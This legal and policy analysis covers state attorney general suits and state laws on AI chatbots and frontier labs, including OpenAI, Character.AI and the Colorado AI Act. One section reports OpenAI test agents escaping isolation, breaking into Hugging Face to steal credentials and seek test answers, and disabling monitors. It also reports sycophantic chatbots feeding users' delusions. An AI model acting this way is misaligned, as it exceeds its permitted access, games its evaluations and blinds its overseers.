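The attorneys general of 42 states and two territories, led by Tennessee, began by sending a warning letter on August 25, 2025 to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Character Technologies, according to MLex's *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions* (2025). Reuters had just reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The attorneys general wrote that the companies had "a legal obligation" to children as consumers, but they gave few instructions.

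A December letter from 42 AGs was much more specific. It concerned "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, meaning replies that flatter users or feed false beliefs, and it asked the companies to:

- test models for these outputs before release, and let outside auditors and academics publish findings without the company's approval
- log harmful incidents, publish how quickly they respond, and notify users who were exposed, much as they would after a data breach
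- display clear, permanent warnings
- keep decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue, and make named executives responsible for them

The companies had until January 16, 2026, to commit to these measures and were asked to schedule meetings, according to the Connecticut Attorney General. The letter had no legal force, but it described what a large majority of AGs would consider reasonable, which few UDAP statutes do.

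On January 8, before the deadline, Kentucky became the first state to sue over chatbot harm. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Character.AI and its two founders, and quotes Shazeer's wish to build the product and "launch as fast as we can." Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chat six weeks before the suit, but Kentucky argued that a child could get around the bar with a fake birth date and that a feature still open to minors showed them explicit romantic stories.

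Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, alleging violations of the state's UDAP statute and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) expressly disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. Florida has also opened a criminal investigation over the Florida State shooting.

On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the suits as coordinated. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that it misled the public about the chatbot's safety. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports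 that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general and that 42 states led by New York are still investigating OpenAI.

Suing separately gives each state a local judge and jury, and its own place in any settlement talks. But eight judges could then order eight different versions of ChatGPT. The states that took Meta to trial avoided that risk by suing together.

Some of the suits also ask for an order barring OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A court would have no agreed test for whether the company had complied, the same problem that made the FTC's order against LabMD unenforceable. The demand for a safer product for teenagers is easier to write into specific terms, and the Meta settlement could serve as a template.

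Because these are consumer protection cases, the states must prove only that OpenAI misled people or treated them unfairly, not that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Many pages of Florida's complaint therefore cover advertising, including posts that described ChatGPT to parents as safe for teenagers and posts that promoted it for managing health care.

A weakness of this approach is that a company accused of promising too much can fix the problem by promising less. OpenAI could add warnings and stop advertising to parents without changing the model. To require a safer chatbot, a state has to rely on a ban on unfair practices, which some states lack, or negotiate for the change.

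OpenAI says it has built protections for teenagers that many rivals lack and that it wants policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company." Meta made the same argument about social media.

### What the state laws require

State legislatures were passing laws on AI companions at the same time. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Washington and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027.

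| | New York | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is AI | At the start and every three hours | When a user could be misled; known minors every three hours | At the start and every three hours; minors every hour | When a user could be misled; minors also get regular reminders |
| Crisis referral | Required | Required; company must publish its protocol | Required; company must publish its protocol | Required; company must publish its protocol |
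| Age checks | None | None | None | None |
| Manipulative design | No rule | No general rule | Barred for minors | Barred for minors |
| Independent audits | None | None; yearly report to the state from July 2027 | None | None; yearly report to the state |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Injured users | Attorney general and injured users | Injured users |
| Penalty | Up to $15,000 a day | $1,000 per violation, or actual losses if higher | As under the state's UDAP statute | $1,000 per violation, or actual losses if higher |

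A Tennessee law in force since July 2026 bars companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, and both the state and consumers can enforce it. Georgia also passed a chatbot law in 2026, which requires disclosures and sets extra rules for minors.

The laws agree most on crisis referral and almost as much on disclosure. A company can satisfy all four laws' disclosure rules by notifying every user at the start, repeating the notice every three hours, and reminding minors every hour. Showing a reminder to one more user costs almost nothing, so the earlier cost model would predict a single nationwide version.

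The ban on manipulative design costs companies more to follow. Washington's ban covers, for example, a chatbot that imitates a romantic partner or presses a child to come back. That behavior may keep people paying for a companion app, so a company has a reason to remove it only where the law requires it.

None of the four laws requires an age check, although many of the duties they impose protect only minors. A company that knows less about its users may therefore have fewer duties. The laws also don't require the independent audits that the AGs asked for in December 2025. An early version of California's bill did, but legislators dropped the requirement.

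The laws also differ on which products they cover. New York's covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions without being prompted, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. California's covers systems that can meet a user's social needs. ChatGPT remembers users and talks about their problems, so it may count as a companion in California, while in New York that could depend on how often it asks how someone is feeling.

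Counting violations will matter as much as it did for fingerprints. Take a California teenager who chats for six hours a day for 100 days on an app that never shows the required reminders. It has missed two a day, or 200. If each missed reminder counts, that user could claim

200 × $1,000 = $200,000,

but if the law allows one claim per person, the figure is $1,000. New York's penalty for the same 100 days would be up to $1.5 million for the whole company, however many users it had. California's law does require an injury, unlike the Illinois fingerprint law, so a user who merely missed some reminders may have no case. In Washington, private suits under the UDAP statute require an injury to business or property, which leaves out the suffering that most of these cases are about.

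None of these laws directly contradict each other, but crisis referral requirements can conflict with privacy protections. To refer a suicidal user to a hotline, a company must first detect the risk, which can create a record. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids." Washington State has a separate health privacy law that restricts collecting such information without consent. A company can probably comply with both requirements by deleting the record after detecting the danger, but the AGs' December letter asked companies to log harmful incidents and notify the people affected, which requires keeping some of the record.

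### Product changes and what prompted them

Companies changed their chatbots repeatedly while these cases and bills were pending. The table sets the main changes beside the events around them.

| When | Lawsuits and politics | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI adds a crisis hotline pop-up and a notice after an hour of use |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue Character.AI; Texas opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and parental controls |
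| August 2025 | Reuters reports on Meta's chatbot rules; 44 AGs write to companies; the Raines sue | OpenAI adds break reminders before the Raine suit; Meta says it will keep its chatbots off romance and self-harm with teenagers |
| September 2025 | The FTC demands information from seven companies; the Senate holds a hearing | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October–November 2025 | California enacts its law; senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s |
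| December 2025–January 2026 | 42 AGs write; Character.AI and Google settle; Kentucky sues; New Mexico's trial against Meta approaches | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages; Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters |
| March–April 2026 | A family sues Google over its Gemini chatbot | Google makes it easier to reach a crisis hotline from Gemini |
| June–August 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI; Meta settles with the states | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |

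The companies made every change through November 2025 before any settlement or judgment in a chatbot case. Character.AI's most drastic step, closing open-ended chat to minors, took effect about six weeks before the company settled with Garcia. OpenAI launched parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. If enforcement caused these changes, it did so through the threat of liability and bad publicity.

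Lawsuits were only part of the pressure on these companies, however. In the ten weeks before Character.AI barred minors, it also faced an FTC inquiry, a Senate hearing, a new California law and a proposed federal ban. The Reuters report prompted both the attorneys general's letter and Meta's action, which came two weeks after the report and four days after the letter. OpenAI introduced break reminders before the Raine suit, but after Garcia's suit had shown the legal risk.

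Character.AI may also have saved money by restricting minors' access. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its monthly revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million, according to bankruptcy figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Minors held about 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts, or 10 percent. If they cost and earned as much as adults did, shutting them out would have saved about $1 million a month in computing and lost at most $530,000 in revenue. The company kept some features for teenagers, so the real saving was smaller. In the earlier cost model, the extra cost of the strict version may have been negative, in which case even a weak legal threat would have been enough to make the company adopt it.

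The changes generally applied nationwide, including in states that had neither sued nor legislated, which is good evidence of a common national practice. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations. The large companies now agree that a 15-year-old should get a different product than an adult does.

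The companies disagree about what a chatbot for teenagers should be. Character.AI removed open-ended conversation, OpenAI kept it with added protections, and Meta suspended its characters but left teenagers its general assistant. This common practice is much looser than Meta's two-hour limit or a technical standard for websites. It also consists mostly of features added around the model, such as age estimates, parental controls and hotline links. Making a chatbot less agreeable with a delusional adult is a different problem, and the public record of changes contains much less about it.

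### Character.AI goes on sale

A company or its buyer can drop a safeguard that the company adopted voluntarily. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, citing high costs, potential litigation liabilities and regulatory pressure. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal costs. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

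Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. They pointed out that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A consent judgment would normally bind a buyer too, but the states had been investigating since the Garcia suit without reaching one, and Kentucky's case was still open.

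The data worried the attorneys general as much as the product. The sale would have included chats in which users discussed self-harm with "therapist" characters, along with the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected, partly because the buyer would not have to follow the company's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data. The Oregon Department of Justice announced in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) that the states had also obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the sale.

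The AGs' objections seem to have partly worked. On December 2 the company announced that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a license and certain other assets. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the buyer will not get the accounts or data of users under 18, whose sale the AGs had been opposing in late November. But the promise protects only the minors the company knows about. Kentucky's complaint describes how easily a child can register as an adult, and the chats of children who did so would go to the buyer with everyone else's.

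The buyer says it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, and the states can still ask the judge to write those standards into the order.

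## State action against OpenAI over loss of control of its AI agents

OpenAI made binding written safety commitments to California and Delaware in October 2025, whereas Character.AI had made no binding promises to the states when it went up for sale. The two states obtained the commitments through a review of OpenAI's corporate structure, without having to sue. Nine months later, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into another company's computers.

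### A charity with a technology company inside it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It later built its business in a for-profit subsidiary, and in 2024 it planned to remove that business from the nonprofit's control.

A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, but the people it is meant to benefit usually cannot sue to enforce this, so attorneys general do. Delaware's AG, Kathy Jennings, could review OpenAI's recapitalization plan because the company had incorporated there. Her office explained in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) that she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity." California's AG, Rob Bonta,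 had authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets in his state. Neither state has this power over Google, Meta or Anthropic, which were never charities.

Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these safety terms, most of which Delaware also secured:

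- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its safety information.
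- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission.
- OpenAI must keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

The attorneys general monitor these terms themselves. California's staff can meet senior company managers every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The state gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission, and the nonprofit pays for any experts the state hires to review the change. But no outside auditor checks whether safety decisions ignore profit, and the agreement sets no penalties. Disputes go to a San Francisco court. Unlike Meta, OpenAI would not be in contempt of court for a breach, because no judge has entered its agreement as an order.

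Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition cited evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But the best evidence that the committee acts also came from that trial, where Kolter testified that it had twice formally requested a delay in releasing a model and had met no resistance.

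### The break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could hack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They stole credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI did not realize its own models were responsible until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

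Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, argues that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required." After agents crashed a server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The group also notes that the Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time board members with no known staff of their own. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. The 2025 agreements are weak here because the committee's power to halt a release has little effect on tests run months earlier.

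In August, 15 attorneys general sent OpenAI a joint letter, described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe. All 15 are Republicans. Bonta, a Democrat, investigated separately and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30.

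That same week, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, also sued OpenAI that week under California's computer crime law. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the group wants an injunction and no damages. The group relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars companies from defending themselves by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

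The nonprofit's case is weakest on whether it was itself injured. It brings the hacking claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofit counts as its loss the staff hours it diverted to briefing regulators and the public. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the argument is not far-fetched. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

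### California's complaint

California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted letters.

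OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other targets that the state named, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI says that most incidents were of low severity. That may be true, but a court can learn little from the count without descriptions of the incidents, and Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to describe them all.

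The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each loss of control were one violation, the penalties would be trivial:

80 × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $400,000.

If a court instead counted each of a million Californians who saw a misleading safety claim, penalties would reach $5 billion. Judges have a good deal of discretion in how they count violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh, counting each piece of misleading marketing material separately.

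The nuisance claim avoids the objection about lack of control that helped defeat Oklahoma's opioid case, because OpenAI was running these agents itself. California's courts have been fairly receptive to nuisance suits and in 2017 upheld one against companies that had promoted lead paint. The state still has to show that the testing threatens a right held by the general public, not just by the companies whose systems the agents entered. Bonta probably talks about power grids and hospitals for this reason, though the agents are not known to have damaged either.

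An OpenAI spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google have acknowledged similar attacks by their models, and that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several labs. The objection is somewhat fair, but it is a weak legal defense because a company usually cannot escape liability on the grounds that its rivals did something similar. OpenAI also says that it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

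Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first court response is probably due in mid-December.

### What a judge could order

An order to test models "with adequate safeguards" would be as vague as the FTC's order against LabMD. A judge or a settlement could set more specific terms. The terms below are illustrations, and California has not demanded them.

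| Aim | A term that a court could check |
|---|---|
| Containment | No hacking tests on a network with any route to the internet |
| Monitoring | A working monitor covers every hacking test, and the test stops if the monitor fails |
| Response | Testing stops when an agent escapes and resumes only after an outside expert approves |
| Notice | OpenAI warns an affected organization within 72 hours |
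| Records | The attorney general gets a list of all incidents every month |

OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the break-in. The monitoring term would have required those monitors. The response term would have prevented the July 7 restart unless an outsider had agreed to it.

Such terms could go out of date within months. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company could therefore comply with an order to run a monitor while its agents switched the monitor off. TJX and the states foresaw the same problem in 2009, but the technology they were dealing with changed more slowly.

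A state judge also has to avoid making testing less useful. Labs remove a model's protections during some tests to learn what it could do without them. An order to keep the protections on would make each test safer, but the lab would know less about the model it was about to release. The 15 attorneys general faced the same tradeoff when they asked OpenAI to stop testing. Most judges lack the background to weigh this tradeoff and would depend on experts hired by the two sides.

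An independent monitor can propose changes to the opioid distributors' order limits, and a similar arrangement would work better for OpenAI than a fixed list of technical requirements. A monitor with access to OpenAI's tests could revise the requirements, and the judge would step in only when the two sides disagreed. This arrangement is easier to negotiate than to impose after a trial.

An order would also bind only OpenAI. Its rivals could keep running cheaper or riskier tests, and other courts could issue OpenAI different orders. Florida wants independent guardrails in place before new models, and some of the eight states that sued in October want limits on models that improve themselves. Because OpenAI develops one set of models for the whole country, it would in practice have to follow the strictest order everywhere, unless the orders contradicted each other.

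### Two laws written for the largest developers

California's law aimed at the most advanced AI, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

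| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large developers, defined in much the same way |
| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
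| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Individuals cannot sue under either law over an unsafe model, though California lets employees sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger. Leaving enforcement to one official per state avoids mass filings like those in Illinois, but the laws may go unused for years, as Texas's biometric law did.

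Either maximum penalty would be a small expense for a company with billions in revenue. The disclosure duties probably matter more, because they create a public promise that the state can compare with the company's conduct. SB 53 also makes it harder for the largest developers to avoid deception claims by promising less, because it requires them to publish a plan and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

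Developers can still write a narrower plan. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. It already had a broader Preparedness Framework from 2023. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that the new one leaves out a commitment to stop development when a model reaches critical capabilities and largely concerns models released to outside users. The Hugging Face attack involved unreleased models. Legal penalties for breaking a promise seem to have encouraged OpenAI to keep its legally enforceable promises separate from its others.

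SB 53 also has a gap that may help explain why California sued under older laws. A loss of control counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The agents stole credentials and code, but nobody was hurt, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report most of the 80 incidents.

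### How alike the labs already are

Most leading labs publish a similar kind of safety plan. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the plans of twelve companies. Nearly all the plans name abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and describe tests for those abilities, protections against theft of the model, and safeguards before release. The plans differ more in where they set their thresholds and how firmly the companies promise to stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

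State enforcement did not start this common approach. Anthropic published the first such plan in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all more than a year before SB 53 became law. Also in May 2024, 16 companies pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish safety plans. Governments organized the pledge, but no regulator could punish a company for breaking it.

The European Union adds legal pressure through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. OpenAI wrote one framework for both Europe and California, as the earlier cost model predicts.

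The labs also share evaluators. METR advised on the earliest safety plans, tests models from several companies and wrote an independent report on the Hugging Face attack. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of four groups that would assess its work from inside the company. An evaluator that works with several labs can spread good precautions among them without any lawsuit. But the companies can redact some of what the evaluators publish, and each can decline to renew an arrangement it dislikes.

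Labs with similar safety plans can still act differently. OpenAI had a published framework when its monitors were not running. Most large websites likewise accept the accessibility guidelines but fail to meet them. State suits may add the most by showing whether labs follow their plans, since a subpoena can reach the records of what a lab actually did. California's dispute with OpenAI over those records may therefore matter more for common practice than the size of any penalty.

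### Sued for wanting to slow down

Private lawsuits can also work against safety. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

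The theory has some basis. Competitors who agree to hold back a better product harm customers much as they would by agreeing to raise prices. Good intentions are not a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous.

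The subscribers' difficulty is proving an agreement. Federal antitrust law allows a company to slow down on its own, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behavior. Similar speeches by several executives are weak evidence. The petitioning doctrine that protected the tobacco companies in *Bedell* also covers asking the government to slow everyone down. And the defendants have kept releasing stronger models, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement to hold them back. When OpenAI paused some training in the summer over a model's hacking ability, it could cite its own safety framework as the reason.

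A weak antitrust case can still change behavior because plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers each paid $240 a year, and a jury found that the slowdown had made the service worth 5 percent less, the loss would be $12 each, or $120 million in total, and the award would be $360 million. A company's lawyers might reasonably tell safety staff to stop discussing thresholds or failed tests with their counterparts at other labs. Lawyers already give breach investigators similar advice about written reports.

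Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the federal government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could shelter deals that have little to do with safety, and the largest labs could use shared rules to keep out smaller ones. Much of what labs want to do is probably legal already, such as sharing information about security flaws or agreeing on how to run a test.

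However, guidance only tells companies what federal officials will challenge. It does not bind subscribers or state attorneys general, who can bring their own antitrust suits. Federal officials also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, so companies have less to rely on. A statutory waiver would give firmer protection. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises, and medical suppliers used such an agreement during the COVID-19 pandemic.

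A settlement with the states might offer labs another route to common safety rules. If several labs negotiated the same testing rules with attorneys general, they could argue, as the tobacco companies did, that the petitioning doctrine protected the deal from antitrust claims. Courts have not tested that argument for AI, and it would protect the negotiated terms better than any side conversations between the labs. If courts accepted it, competitors could be freer to adopt a common safety rule when a state is suing them than when they propose one themselves.

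## The Colorado AI Act and federal attempts to override state AI laws

California is suing OpenAI mainly under laws that are older than AI, while Colorado tried to set out companies' duties in advance. In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on how companies use AI to make decisions about people. Two years later it replaced that law before any of it took effect. Meanwhile, Congress and the White House looked for ways to stop states from passing such laws.

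### What the 2024 act required

The act applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education, legal services or essential public services. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), it aimed to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. For example, the law could apply to hiring software that ranks older applicants lower because it learned from the records of a company that mostly hired young people, even if nobody intended that result.

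Companies that built such systems (developers) and companies that used them (deployers) both had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers had to tell deployers each system's purpose, the kind of data used to train it and its known risks. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year and tell people that AI was involved. Anyone who got an unfavorable decision was entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from much of this.

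A violation of the AI act counted as a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's UDAP statute, with a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation. Consumers can normally sue under that statute, but the AI act barred them from doing so and gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it. Legislators had good reason to be cautious about private suits, which had proved expensive in Illinois even though the rule there was as simple as getting a signature. Colorado's requirement of "reasonable care" against discrimination is much harder to pin down. With one enforcer, who could also write rules, companies would get a single interpretation of the law. The drawback, as with Texas's fingerprint law, is that the law goes unenforced if the attorney general is busy with something else.

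Governor Jared Polis signed the act with misgivings and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect on February 1, 2026. They could not agree on revisions, and in a special session in August 2025 they postponed the start date to June 30, 2026.

### A pause without a ruling

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado in federal court to block the Colorado AI Act. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case against the state, and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed that same day to pause enforcement. A court order halting enforcement followed within three days. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, describes these events in a Washington Legal Foundation commentary and considers the case a win for the department.

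Colorado had already agreed to the pause, and it rewrote its act before any court had ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The win therefore gave other states no precedent on whether a law like Colorado's is constitutional. The suit probably sped up the legislature's work, but Polis and the business lobby had wanted a narrower law since 2024.

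Jung also points out that this would be hard to repeat across the country. A lawsuit can challenge only one statute at a time, and in Colorado the government could rely on a private company's existing lawsuit. The government would face more obstacles if it sued alone.

### Notices in place of risk programs

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers technology that processes personal data to make, guide or assist the same kinds of important decisions. According to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, the law mostly requires companies to disclose information. Deployers must notify people before using the technology. After an unfavorable decision, they have 30 days to explain it in plain language, describe the software's role and say how to request a meaningful human review. Developers must still describe a system's uses and limits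 to the companies that deploy it.

Enforcement stays with the attorney general. Until 2030, a company gets 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. If someone wins a discrimination suit under other state laws, the developer and deployer share liability according to fault. EPIC, the privacy group that also criticized the Meta settlement, objected that the rewrite removed many of the act's safety and testing requirements. That loss matters because an impact assessment might have found a fault in tenant-screening software before a landlord used it, whereas a rejected tenant learns from a notice only that software was involved.

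Even under the narrower law, it is difficult to decide which software is covered. The law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, and Weiser's office asked the public whether that threshold should be low or high. In his October draft of the rules, he promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026) replied for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise isn't binding, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also complained of possible conflicts with existing laws.

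California's own rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different" in *A view from DC*. California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado's rules, but not California's, would probably cover software that scores job applicants for a manager who then makes a real choice. A national employer could satisfy both states by sending every applicant the Colorado notice, which costs little. Human review of rejected applicants costs much more, so under the earlier cost model the employer is more likely to offer it only in Colorado.

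### From a moratorium to a task force

The first serious federal attempt to override these laws came in 2025, when the House put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz promoted a version in the Senate, but on July 1 senators voted 99–1 to remove it. Opposition to the ban was weaker than the vote suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the ban, published her own bill to preempt conflicting state laws.

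By November 2025, Republican leaders were already circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). After that effort also failed, President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, creating an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband program funding from states with "onerous" AI laws and told other agencies to look for ways to displace those laws.

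An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. Preemption comes from the Constitution, statutes, and regulations that a statute authorizes, so the task force can only argue in court that a state law already conflicts with one of these. Most of the agencies missed the order's March deadline, and by late June the Commerce Department had not named the states that stood to lose money.

In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The FTC argues that a state could force a company to alter accurate AI output to avoid unequal results, and so make the company deceive its customers. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In any case, a policy statement would only announce the agency's view, which a court could ignore.

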